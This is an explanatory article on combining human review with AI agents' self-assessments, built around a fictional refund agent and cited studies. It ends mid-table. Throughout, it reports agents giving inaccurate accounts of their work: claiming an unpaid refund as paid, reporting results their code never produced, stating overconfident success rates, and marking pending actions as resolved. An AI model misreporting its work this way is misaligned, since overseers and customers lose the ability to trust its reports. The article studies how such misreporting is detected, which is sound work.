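# Combining human review with an AI agent's assessment of its own work

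## The cycle of self-assessment, human review and use

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. It might search a company's files, fix a program and run the tests, or look up an order and refund the customer. When it finishes, it can report whether it succeeded, and a person can also review the work. The agent's report costs almost nothing to produce but is often wrong. People usually judge the work better, but they don't have time to review everything an agent does. Most teams that run agents therefore use both, and the hard part is combining them so that what a reviewer learns from one case affects the many that follow.

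Combining human review with a model's assessment is already common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on 20 case studies and a survey of deployed systems. Among the 31 systems whose developers described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the output and 52% on a language model acting as judge. The sample is small, but in the case-study interviews, every team that used a model as judge paired it with human review.

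An invented company makes the problem concrete. Its agent handles 1,000 refund cases a week and gets 200 of them wrong. The agent flags 100 cases as doubtful, and 80 of those are wrong. Of the 900 it does not flag, 120 are wrong. In case 417 it reports an $80 refund as paid while the payment request is still pending. (All of these figures are fictional, and round on purpose.)

### The parts

The *trace* is the stored log of the agent's steps, tool calls and results on one task. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Trace grading* counts the model's reasoning steps as part of the trace. A trace is good evidence of what the agent tried, but weaker evidence of what actually happened. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its log may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database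 contains a reservation. The same distinction applies to case 417, which involves money.

The *self-assessment* is the agent's own statement of what it did, what remains unresolved and how likely it is to have succeeded. It can be very short. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tests agents that write code to control robots. The agent ends an attempt by submitting a written report and a yes-or-no claim of success, and the testers compare the claim with an independent verifier's result. A claim of success on a failed attempt is an overclaim, as in Case 417, and a claim of failure on a successful attempt is an underclaim. If a second copy of the same model reads the trace afterwards and gives an opinion, that is a separate review and not a self-assessment, though perhaps not a very independent review.

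*Human review* is a person's judgement of one piece of agent work, either completed or proposed. Reviewing proposed work matters because some errors are hard to undo. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes a company where an agent recommends repairs to live computer systems, but engineers carry them out.

The *record* is a fixed-format entry that holds the self-assessment, the evidence, the human verdict and the decision on one case. A thumbs-down or a correction typed into a chat does not hold all of these. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) builds an evaluation system around such a record, which stays with a case from the agent's first action to the last time anyone relies on the result.

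Finally, a *downstream component* is any part of the system that reads the records and acts on them. Without one, the reviewers' work has no effect on the system. Examples include a training run, a store of lessons for the agent to read, and a release gate, which is a test that a changed agent must pass before the company puts it into use. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that evaluation should settle actual decisions, such as whether to deploy an agent, roll it back or give it more autonomy.

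### One turn, using case 417

The agent *acts* by looking up the order and sending a payment request for $80. It then *assesses itself* and writes that it has paid the refund.

Next, software *checks* the claim against outside evidence, meaning facts from a source the agent did not write. For a refund, the obvious source is the payment ledger, which in this case still shows the request as pending. Gao also begins with a refund agent that reports success, and says a checker would want to know whether the money moved exactly once and whether the agent modified only the authorised order, neither of which a fluent closing message can establish.

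Somebody then has to choose which cases people will review. A score or a rule can flag doubtful cases, and a mismatch between claim and ledger makes a good rule. But the company also needs a random audit, in which people review a random sample of the unflagged cases, because those contain 120 of the 200 errors. Two of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* work roughly this way. They use a model as a judge, and experts review the answers in which the judge has low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest.

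The *review* of case 417 has to treat the agent's report and the refund separately. The report was false when the agent wrote it, but the refund has neither succeeded nor failed, since the money may still arrive. Gao distinguishes "satisfied", "violated" and "unresolved" for this reason, and the distinction changed his test results. Over 30 completed runs, a check of the final goal alone gave 23 passes and 7 failures. A check of all the obligations gave 23 passes, 2 failures and 5 unresolved cases, in which the right action depended on a clarification that never came. If the reviewer of the refund can only choose between "paid" and "failed", the next component may send the $80 again.

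Then the company has to *reconcile* the agent's claim, the ledger and perhaps the verdicts of two reviewers who disagree. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which people and agents work together, sets out one procedure for auditing its model judges. Two people label each sampled item independently, and a third settles any disagreements. The settled verdict and the decision go into the record.

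The company then *uses* the record and *measures again*. A verdict on last month's agent may not apply to this month's, so Gao's system checks that the evidence and version details behind an old verdict still match before a current report can rely on that verdict. The company also needs to measure the self-assessment again, because the way an agent reports can affect its work. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compared arrangements for having agents report progress and end a task, and found that the task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower under one than under another.

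### A fast loop and a slow loop

These steps form two loops, one much faster than the other. The fast loop corrects one piece of work. For case 417, it ends when the company has corrected the message to the customer and confirmed that the payment went through. This loop does not change the agent, so the agent will make the same mistake again.

The slow loop changes the agent or the evaluators that judge it. The company might add an instruction never to report a refund as paid until the ledger shows a completed payment, turn case 417 into a permanent test in the release gate, or retrain the model. Anthropic's guide defines the agent under evaluation as the model together with the software around it, so adding an instruction changes the agent, as retraining does. One case is weak evidence for a change that will affect a thousand cases a week, so the slow loop uses many records.

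The two loops also differ in how many customers a mistake affects. If a reviewer gets case 417 wrong, it affects one customer, while a wrong lesson that the company lets into the agent affects all of them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes this argument in *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, which tells developers to test changes offline and release them gradually, and warns against agents that modify themselves while running on noisy feedback. It also recommends alarms on the feedback pipeline, since a pipeline that has silently stopped looks much like an agent with no problems. This is a vendor's engineering advice and isn't backed by an experiment, but the reasoning seems right.

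*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) gives a good reason to correct the evaluators as well as the agent. It describes an "inner" loop that corrects the evaluators and an "outer" loop that corrects the agent, both of which are slow loops as the term is used here. Ren and Ahn studied a business-analysis agent that their own team operates. To save money, they had first shown the evaluating models only the beginning and end of long answers, and an audit found that a median of about 6% of a long report's text reached the evaluators. When the evaluators read the full text of the same 20 reports, the average quality score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share of reports free of internal contradictions fell from 90% to 5%, although the agent had not changed. Without the inner loop, a team would have gone on believing the 90% figure. Ren and Ahn offer less evidence on the outer loop,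 because none of the three fixes they derived was live when they wrote.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Airbnb, describes a slow loop that did reach a live service. (The "agents" in the title are human support staff.) The software offered a staff member two candidate replies to a customer. The staff member recorded which was better, whether they used it, whether the software had consulted relevant documents and what information was missing. Human and model reviewers looked for conflicts between these annotations and what the staff member sent. The team filtered the annotations, retrained the models, tested them and put them back into service. Forty staff members annotated more than 5,000 cases, and an update that had taken three months now took weeks. Helpfulness rose from 0.658 to 0.713 on the team's scale. However, retraining on ordinary offline labels had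 already raised it to 0.691, so the live loop accounts for the faster updates but less than half of the gain in helpfulness. The loop also relied on people's judgements, which models helped to check and filter, and did not include the reply-writing model's assessment of its own work.

### Where the two halves came from

The human review part of the cycle builds on earlier work on learning from preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily specify, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict such choices from a database of them, and the agent trained against its predictions. These three processes ran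 at the same time, so the agent kept producing new behaviour for people to compare. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the backflip took about an hour of their time. To choose which pairs to show people, the researchers trained several reward models and selected the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This made results worse on some tasks, which is a reason for caution about reviewing only the doubtful cases. Developers later applied the same basic method to language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

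Methods for agents to assess their own work took shape in 2023. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which the agent reads before its next try. Without any change to the model's weights, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game, although the evaluator there was a hand-written rule that caught repeated or overlong sequences of actions. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model draft, criticise and rewrite its work, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. The gain on mathematics was close to zero. In 94% of cases, one model's feedback on its own maths solutions was that everything looked good; when an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose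 above 5 points. Later research has mostly refined this finding. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reviews evidence that models have more trouble finding their errors than fixing them. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that a model asked to revise without new information more or less generates another answer; for the refund agent, that information would come from the ledger or a person. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect may vary with the kind of task.

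### Measuring how good the flag is

Here is the invented company's week in full:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

(In real life nobody has this table. The company learns about the 80 by reviewing the flagged cases, and has to estimate the 120 from an audit.)

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities of success and actual success rates. The flagged cases are right 20% of the time and the unflagged ones about 87% of the time, so a well-calibrated agent would state roughly those probabilities. If it claimed 99% for every unflagged case, it would be overconfident by about 12 points on those cases. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found far greater overconfidence in real agents, some of which succeeded on 22% of tasks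 but predicted 77%. Calibration is not enough, though, because an agent that got 80% of refunds right and stated "80%" for every one would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the company decide which ones to review.

That help comes from *discrimination*, or how well a score separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that the score marks a randomly chosen wrong case as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. The refund agent flags 40% of its wrong cases (80 of 200) and 2.5% of its right ones (20 of 800). In 39% of such pairs, only the wrong case is flagged (0.40 × 0.975). In 59.5%, the two cases tie because both are flagged or neither is. The AUROC is therefore 0.39 + 0.595/2, or about 0.69. Although the flag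 is correct four times out of five, its AUROC is no higher because it misses 60% of the errors and doesn't rank the 900 cases it leaves unflagged.

Calibration and discrimination can also fail to improve together in practice. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the assessing model to look for bugs. But estimates made before the work began tended to discriminate better than a standard review afterwards, even though the model had less information, and the differences were not always significant.

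*Agreement* is how often two judgements of the same cases coincide. The flag agrees with the truth in 860 cases of 1,000, which is 86% and sounds excellent. But most refunds are fine and most go unflagged, so a good deal of agreement would occur by luck. If the agent scattered its 100 flags at random, flag and truth would coincide on "wrong" in 2% of cases (0.10 × 0.20) and on "right" in 72% (0.90 × 0.80), for a total of 74%. Kappa measures the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was available:

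kappa = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.46

An agent that never flagged anything would agree with the truth 80% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

The same calculation works for two reviewers or two models. When Ren and Ahn had two Claude models label the outcome of conversations directly, kappa was 0.63. It was 0.81 when the models only established small facts and fixed rules produced the label. For numerical scores, the counterpart of kappa is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. The ICC for Ren and Ahn's quality scores was 0.86. Both raters were models from the same company, so they could agree closely while making the same mistake.

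## Designing the shared record, and what it adds to informal notes

A reviewer who opens case 417 could leave a comment: "We told the customer the refund went through. It hasn't yet." The comment is true, it takes ten seconds to write, and a colleague who read it would know roughly what to do. But it is hard to use for anything else. An engineer who wanted to know how often the agent reports pending payments as paid would have to read every comment, and still wouldn't know which version of the agent handled this case. The comment is also of little use to software that decides whether to send a payment again.

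Here is the same case as a record (again with invented details):

| Field | Entry for case 417 | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Refund $80 on a returned order | Software |
| Versions | Agent 14, instructions 6, record format 2 | Software |
| Claim A | "I sent a payment request for $80." Evidence: trace, step 5 | Agent |
| Claim B | "I have paid the refund." Evidence: the payment ledger at 14:10 shows the request as pending | Agent; software adds the ledger entry |
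| Unresolved items | Agent: none. Software: one payment request without a final result | Agent and software |
| Probability of success | 0.95 that the customer receives $80 exactly once | Agent, before the review |
| Human verdict | Claim A true. Claim B false when written. Refund unresolved | Reviewer |
| Error type | Pending action reported as complete. First wrong step: 6 | Reviewer |
| Correction | Tell the customer the payment is pending | Reviewer |
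| Decision | Correct the message, do not pay again, check the ledger tomorrow | Reviewer |
| Who or what reads it | Payments queue today; release gate, as a possible test | Software |
| Note | "The payment tool returns 'accepted', which is easy to misread." | Reviewer |

### The fields

The table keeps what the agent wrote separate from what the reviewer concluded. Agentic DevOps' *Agent Signals*, an open format for agents' reports, does this with two documents. After a task, the agent writes an "execution signal" with ratings of its own work, and a person or a separate agent writes an "outcome signal" with a rating of the result. Both include the format version and the same run number, which lets software join them. If the reviewer of case 417 replaced the agent's "paid" with "pending", the entry would be correct, but the company would lose the evidence that the agent got it wrong.

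MLflow, a tool for logging and evaluating AI applications, also stores where each judgement came from. The examples in Databricks' *Label during development* give each judgement a name, a value, a reason and a source, which may be a reviewer's email address or the name of the model that acted as judge. MLflow requires a source but fills in "code" when nobody names one for a piece of feedback, so a script that omits the source could record a reviewer's verdict as the output of a program. MLflow also has a field for errors in the evaluation itself, which helps distinguish a judge that crashed from one that found a fault in the agent.

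Case 417 has two claims because one is true and the other is false, and a single verdict couldn't show that. Each claim needs a pointer to evidence because the agent's report alone is often not enough to check it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes research agents that reported results their code did not produce or methods they never ran, with no sign of either in the finished manuscript.

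The record keeps the verdict and the correction separate because they have different uses. Databricks' *Human feedback* describes the same split in MLflow, where "feedback" is a judgement of what the application produced and an "expectation" is what it should have produced. The feedback on case 417, that claim B was false, applies only to that message, and next month's agent will write a different one. The expectation, that the agent should tell the customer the payment is pending, can be used to test any agent in the same situation. Databricks assumes that a given input always has the same expectation. For refunds, this holds only if the input includes the state of the ledger, since the right reply to the same customer changes once the money arrives. The record therefore has to store the ledger entry and when the software read it.

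A correction is probably the most useful thing a reviewer can write. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and had models repair them with varying amounts of simulated feedback. A small model fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it. A larger model gained less (86%, 90%, 93% and 96%) because it found most of the errors without help. A thumbs-down is equivalent to the weakest feedback in this experiment, while a free comment can be equivalent to the strongest if the reviewer happens to include the fix.

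The error type lets the company count similar cases, but it is the field most likely to cause trouble. *TRAIL*, an existing list of agent errors, has separate categories for deviating from the task and for doing something other than the task. In an example from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), an agent skipped a planned search and answered from information it already had, and annotators applied both categories to that single mistake. Counts of either category would therefore be misleading. People can classify errors reasonably well when the definitions are clear. Five experts who classified bug reports for *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.70 on root causes and 0.60 on symptoms. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students matched the benchmark's labels 84.7% of the time on where a risk came from, and equally often on what harm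 it did, but how the agent had failed was more ambiguous.

It also helps to record the earliest mistake that led to a failure. The reviewers for *CUADebug* (2026), a project on agents that operate computers, learned to distinguish that mistake from the final symptom. They recorded the step where it occurred, along with an error label, evidence, a correction, their confidence and any notes. In case 417, the symptom is that a customer was misinformed. The earliest mistake, which an engineer can address, is that the agent took "accepted" to mean "paid".

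The probability needs a definition of success. In the table, success means that the customer receives $80 exactly once. That may still happen, so the agent's 0.95 isn't yet wrong even though its report is. Without such a definition, an accurate self-assessment can get a bad score, as the *Agent Signals* format shows. The agent rates its accuracy, completeness and confidence from 1 to 5, and the sample code describes confidence as how sure the agent is of its other ratings. Agentic DevOps then computes calibration as 5 minus the gap between the agent's confidence and the reviewer's rating of quality. Suppose an agent is certain that it failed, so it rates its accuracy 1 and its confidence 5, and the reviewer agrees and rates the quality 1. The calibration score is 5 − |5 − 1| = 1, the worst possible, even though the agent's report was entirely right.

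The decision is separate from the verdict because nobody can tell from "unresolved" whether to pay again. The field for readers is meant to stop the company from collecting records that nobody uses. Agentic DevOps draws on hundreds of sessions in which agents repaired software, though it gives no figures. It reports that agents skip the self-assessment unless it is compulsory, and that developers close the session once the agent has said goodbye. The software running the agent should therefore collect the self-assessment before it lets the agent sign off.

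Every extra field takes reviewers' time, and a long form can also produce worse answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who scored chatbot answers on many criteria mixed the criteria up, for instance by treating depth as correctness. Software can supply the identifiers, the ledger entry and the list of unfinished actions for case 417, leaving the reviewer four short entries and an optional note.

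### Small questions instead of overall scores

The human verdict in the table consists of small judgements about separate claims, instead of one mark out of five for the whole case. The most detailed evidence for this choice comes from Ren and Ahn's study of their business-analysis agent. They sampled 107 of 4,393 sessions, giving extra weight to difficult ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether an answer dealt with the task, reached a conclusion or contradicted itself.

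Fixed rules turned these answers into scores. The quality score was

score = delivered × (number of "yes" answers / number of applicable questions)

where "delivered" is 1 if the answer reached the user and 0 if it didn't. An answer that arrived and passed four of five applicable questions scored 0.8. Another set of rules labelled whole sessions. A session was "blocked" if the user gave up or showed frustration, and otherwise "struggled" if the user had to do something like repeat a request.

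Ren and Ahn compared these scores with the models' overall impressions. On 259 answers, agreement between the two models (ICC) was 0.86 for the checklist score and 0.81 for an overall mark from 1 to 5. The gap was larger for the labels on whole sessions, where the kappas were 0.81 and 0.63, as mentioned earlier.

Both results favour small questions but probably exaggerate their advantage. Ren and Ahn included a question in the score only if the two models agreed on it well enough, then measured how well the same models agreed on the score, apparently using the same answers. The overall marks had no such filter. In the session labelling, 46 of the 107 sessions went into an "outcome unknown" group because they had a single turn and no sign of trouble. Counting turns requires no judgement, so applying the rules to those sessions was easier than having a model guess how the user felt.

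The threshold for admitting a question was a kappa of 0.60, which Ren and Ahn describe as an empirical choice. Rounding to two decimals let in two items with kappas of 0.599 and 0.596. The models reached 0.93 on whether an answer came to a conclusion, but only 0.21 on whether the agent was "overclaiming". Opus flagged 53 instances of overclaiming and Sonnet 15, so at least 38 of Opus's flags had no match in Sonnet's. Ren and Ahn removed the overclaiming question and other unreliable items until they could write better definitions, and the number of flags for breaches of the agent's specification fell from 63 to 14.

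The refund company needs to keep checking for overclaiming, because that is what went wrong in case 417. But the question "Did the agent overclaim?" requires a judgment about how much is too much. The company can instead ask "Did the agent report the payment as complete?" and "Did the ledger show a completed payment at that time?", then use a rule to combine the answers. Ren and Ahn have not tested a replacement of this kind, but it follows the method that worked for their other items. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) sets out a similar way to find questions that need rewriting. It compares a person's answers with a model's on each item of a checklist for published studies, revises the checklist, and tests the new version in other fields.

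None of these agreement figures establishes that the answers were right, as Ren and Ahn's own audit shows. The question about contradictions passed the agreement test when the models read only fragments of the long reports, but its results did not hold up once they read the full text. The two models had agreed because they had read the same fragments. Reading only fragments could also make reports look worse than they were. Only 38% of long reports seemed to cover every part of the request when the models saw fragments, compared with 89% of the 20 they read in full. A record should therefore include how much of the evidence the evaluator saw.

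Fixed rules can be consistently wrong too. One of Ren and Ahn's keyword rules searched for the Chinese word for "human", and 87% of its hits were "artificial intelligence", which begins with the same two characters.

A model's verdict may also depend little on the question, so two models can agree perfectly even if both ignore it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the answer under evaluation unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 17% of pairs in one set and 32% in another.

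Human raters would not necessarily solve this. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling tasks of 14 studies and found that recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On the seven harder tasks, agreement between people was only 0.28 on a scale similar to kappa, so human labels were not a reliable standard either. Using models from different companies partly addresses the worry about shared mistakes, though the models could still miss the same failures. For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 labelled 10,000 chat transcripts and disagreed on 6%, using a method that the researchers preferred to judging the raw transcripts directly.

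Ren and Ahn acknowledge that they need a set of human verdicts to check against. They compared two ways of using models, but did not compare either with comments that people wrote. Their results are a reason to prefer small questions to overall scores, but they don't show whether a record is better than a comment.

### A field for unresolved matters

Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, came close to testing whether the refund agent would have admitted that the payment was pending if the record had a place for it. The experiment used a scenario from earlier work by Huang and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol read 100 synthetic logs in which an agent made a query and got an answer, then made a broader query that the tool accepted but never answered. Each log ended with a question from the user that only the broader query could settle. Each log also had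 a twin in which the missing answer arrived.

The model had to reply to the user and add a record in one of two fixed formats. One contained only a list of findings, while the other had a section where the model had to list unresolved matters or state that there were none. With that section, the model disclosed the missing result in the record for 29 of the 100 logs, compared with 5 for the plain list. It never reported a missing result in the twins. In a second run, the disclosure counts were 30 and 6.

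In 71 of the 100 logs (70 in the second run), the model recorded that nothing remained open while the query was still pending. A wrong entry is arguably worse than having no field, because a program that reads "nothing open" may treat it as the result of a check. All the records were valid according to their formats, so a format check would not have caught the error.

The record also didn't reveal anything that the reply had left out. In the second run, Rocchia compared each record with the reply it accompanied. Both mentioned the gap in 30 cases, and neither did in the other 70. The model may have copied its reply into the record, or the same features of a log may have determined whether it noticed the gap when writing each. The results fit both explanations.

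A short instruction to be honest had a larger effect than the record on what the user would read. Without any special instruction, the model left the gap out of 73 of 100 replies. Asking for the record with the unresolved section reduced this only to 70, while adding "Be honest in your response" reduced it to 9. Most of the honest replies still answered the question from the old data and added a caveat, which for a refund would be something like "I have paid you, although the payment may be pending". A model judge produced these counts. Rocchia labelled 48 of the replies by hand and agreed with the judge on whether 46 of them mentioned the gap. The judge was less accurate at recognising replies that refused to answer without the missing data, so Rocchia draws no conclusion about whether the record or the honesty instruction produced more of those.

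The model could notice the gap. Before the experiment, Rocchia asked it directly whether any tool call had left data missing, and it answered yes for all 110 logs. All of them did have missing data, so a model that always answered yes would also have passed. Still, a specific question such as "Which actions have no final result?" seems more promising than an open request to list unresolved matters.

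The experiment covers one model and one scenario, and the longer format differed from the short one in many ways besides the unresolved section. Rocchia also wrote the tool the format comes from, though the experiment's rules were public before the model produced its outputs. The results don't show what happens when the model writes the record after the reply, or when a second model writes it.

Rocchia's lesson applies to case 417. The agent's "none" should be checked against something observable or marked as the agent's own statement. The trace contains a payment request with no final result, which software can find without asking the agent. The table therefore has both entries.

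### What informal notes catch

A comment box lets reviewers report errors that nobody thought of when writing the list of error types. Suppose the refund agent starts apologising in words that admit legal liability, and no category in the company's list fits. A reviewer who can only choose from the list will pick something close or "no error", while one who can write a comment will ask whether the company should be admitting liability.

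For this reason, researchers who study agent failures tend to start with notes. For *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026), two annotators went through agents' work on 150 tasks step by step, writing notes and giving each problem a provisional category. They then merged and refined the categories as they worked through another 450 tasks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* also based its list of failures on experts' open reading of agents' work. Three experts then tried the list on 50 cases and kept adding, merging and clarifying categories until they agreed. Both groups ended up with a form they couldn't have written before reading the agents' work.

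Reviewers also change their minds about what counts as an error. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes this "criteria drift" among nine practitioners judging a model that extracted names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. Some wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which hid the fact that the reviewer no longer agreed with those grades.

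Later studies had similar findings. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team whose experts made their criteria more descriptive as they reviewed them, and noticed disagreements with the model judge once they saw its scores beside real outputs. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 practitioners a tool for correcting a model's scoring by chatting with it, and the practitioners also discovered their criteria as they read.

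But free text also caused problems in these studies. Some of Chopra and colleagues' participants couldn't put the change they wanted into words, and small changes in wording affected the scores unpredictably. One participant asked for a definite rule capping the score of short essays. In Shankar and colleagues' study, three of the nine participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and wanted to grade each criterion separately. People seem to want free text while they are working out which criteria matter, and a structured form once they know.

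A form can have room for both. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which concerns harmful patterns in models' reasoning, let annotators choose "Other" and explain why no category fitted. The refund company could read those explanations every month and add a new error type when several describe the same problem. It would then have to raise the version number of the record format and relabel the old cases or leave them out of any comparison, since a reviewer in March couldn't have chosen a category added in June.

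Reviewers' standards can change even when the categories stay fixed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on unchanged models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The share also rose among returning voters, whom the researchers identified imperfectly by network address, so newcomers with higher standards can't explain all of the increase. Voters' rankings stayed much the same, and the stronger model's share of the votes that chose a winner showed no trend in 2024, when most people voted.

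These were judgements of chatbot answers, where taste matters more than it does for refunds. Reviewers' standards don't affect whether $80 arrived, but they do affect whether the message to the customer counts as clear enough. If reviewers approve fewer messages in June than in January, the agent may have got worse or the reviewers may have got stricter. Chen and colleagues suggest dating every verdict and having people judge some unchanged reference cases in each period. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) applies the same principle to individual raters. Each person scored a control idea in two waves, and the researchers subtracted the change from that person's later ratings.

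The most direct evidence for informal notes comes from corrections that people type into a chat unprompted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted such corrections from real conversations and gave them to models that were revising the original answers. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the user's comment and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. The study used another model to judge whether each problem was resolved, and its agreement with a human check on these real conversations was poor (a kappa of 0.24), so the size of the gain is uncertain.

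A model also had difficulty recognising what those comments contained. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real cases in which the larger model fixed the problem only when it had the user's comment. When a stronger model compared the revisions made with and without the comment, it preferred the fixed one in just 34% of these cases. If that result holds up, an agent and a model judge could fill in every field of a record and still miss a problem that an annoyed customer would mention in one line.

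Informal comments need sorting before anyone acts on them, though. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classified only 48% of the comments they found as ones that should apply to other users who asked the same thing. Many of the rest were personal, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. If a team turned every complaint into an instruction, its agent would apply individual customers' preferences to everyone. A reviewer uses the record's decision field to specify whether a comment concerns one customer or all of them.

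### Whether the format itself helps

The obvious test would have some reviewers fill in a record and others write free comments on the same agent's mistakes, then measure which led to better work. A non-exhaustive search found no such trial.

The closest experiment uses feedback from a program. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two fairly small models play 50 short text-based games by submitting a plan of up to four commands. When a plan failed, a checking program gave the model feedback and let it try again, up to four attempts in all. The feedback was sometimes only an error message that a certain command was not allowed, and sometimes also included the location of the mistake, the command the model had tried, and a list of commands that would have been allowed. Ray and Goyal presented these same details either as ordinary prose or as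 a record with named fields.

| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won, Qwen 14B | Games won, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error message only | 28% | 16% |
| Record with location and attempted command | 36% | 18% |
| Prose with location, attempted command and allowed commands | 70% | 58% |
| Record with location, attempted command and allowed commands | 72% | 58% |

The details improved the results enormously, but presenting them as a record made almost no further difference. With only 50 games, the experiment could have missed a difference of about 10 percentage points either way. The record did save a few attempts (130 in total rather than 147 for one model, 149 rather than 161 for the other). Nearly all of the improvement came from the list of allowed commands, which gave the model alternatives. This fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding that explaining the fix helps more than describing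 the problem.

A structured record still has advantages over comments. Ray and Goyal's program included every detail in both the prose and the record, but people don't always do so. The reviewer who wrote "It hasn't yet" left out the correction, the agent's version and the decision about paying again. A form with a required field for each would have prompted the reviewer to add them. Prose also worked in this experiment because the model had only one message to read. An engineer with a thousand messages needs to count and sort them, and a payments system needs to find the entry that forbids a second payment. Ray and Goyal make a similar point about logging and routing but did not measure it.

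If a team has only a comment box, the easiest improvement is probably to put two questions above it, "What should the agent have done?" and "How do you know?" The missing trial would also be fairly easy to run. The refund company could randomly assign mistakes to reviewers with the full form, the two questions or an empty box, and have the same engineers work from all the reviews. It would need to count the reviewers' minutes as well as the repaired mistakes, because a reviewer who spends five minutes on a form for one case could have commented on several others in that time.

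## Asking the agent to assess its own work

The 0.95 in the record for case 417 depends partly on how the company asked for it. The agent might have given a different number if the company had asked before the agent sent the payment request, or had asked what could be wrong with the refund. A second copy of the same model might also have given a different number. The company can change most of these conditions by editing a prompt, so it helps to know which changes improve the answer.

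### When to ask, what to ask and whom

An estimate made before the task can only reflect how difficult the case looks. That may be enough to send a difficult refund to a person before the agent has moved any money, but the agent can't know that this particular payment will get stuck. An estimate made during the task could let the company stop a run that is going badly. After the task, the assessor has the most evidence, including the payment tool's reply, but the agent may already have sent the money.

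The wording of the request also matters, as it did when Rocchia told a model to be honest. An agent is more likely to find the missing ledger entry when told "Find what is wrong with this refund" than when asked "Is the refund complete?", which invites a list of what went well.

The company then has to choose an assessor. The session that did the work has every step of it in context, but it has also just told the customer that the money has gone out. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, all of which overstated the actual success rate. It suggests that an agent has an incentive to justify an action it has committed to. A fresh copy of the same model has no earlier statement to defend, but it may well misread "accepted" in the same way. A model from another company might avoid that mistake. The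 case for a fresh copy is plausible but rests mostly on this reasoning, because nobody seems to have compared one with the original session on the same tasks.

### Predictions by three coding models

Kaddour and colleagues compared several of these options in February 2026. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software projects. The tasks are fairly large, averaging 107 changed lines across four files. An agent succeeds if its patch (the set of code changes it submits) passes the benchmark's tests. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks.

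For each model, a fresh copy then estimated the probability of success. The results therefore describe how a model judges work done by another copy of itself, and the session that wrote the patch might have answered differently. The assessor could read files and search the project's history, but could not run code. Before the task, it saw only the task description and the project. During the task, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. In one version of this last review, the assessor was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

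| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
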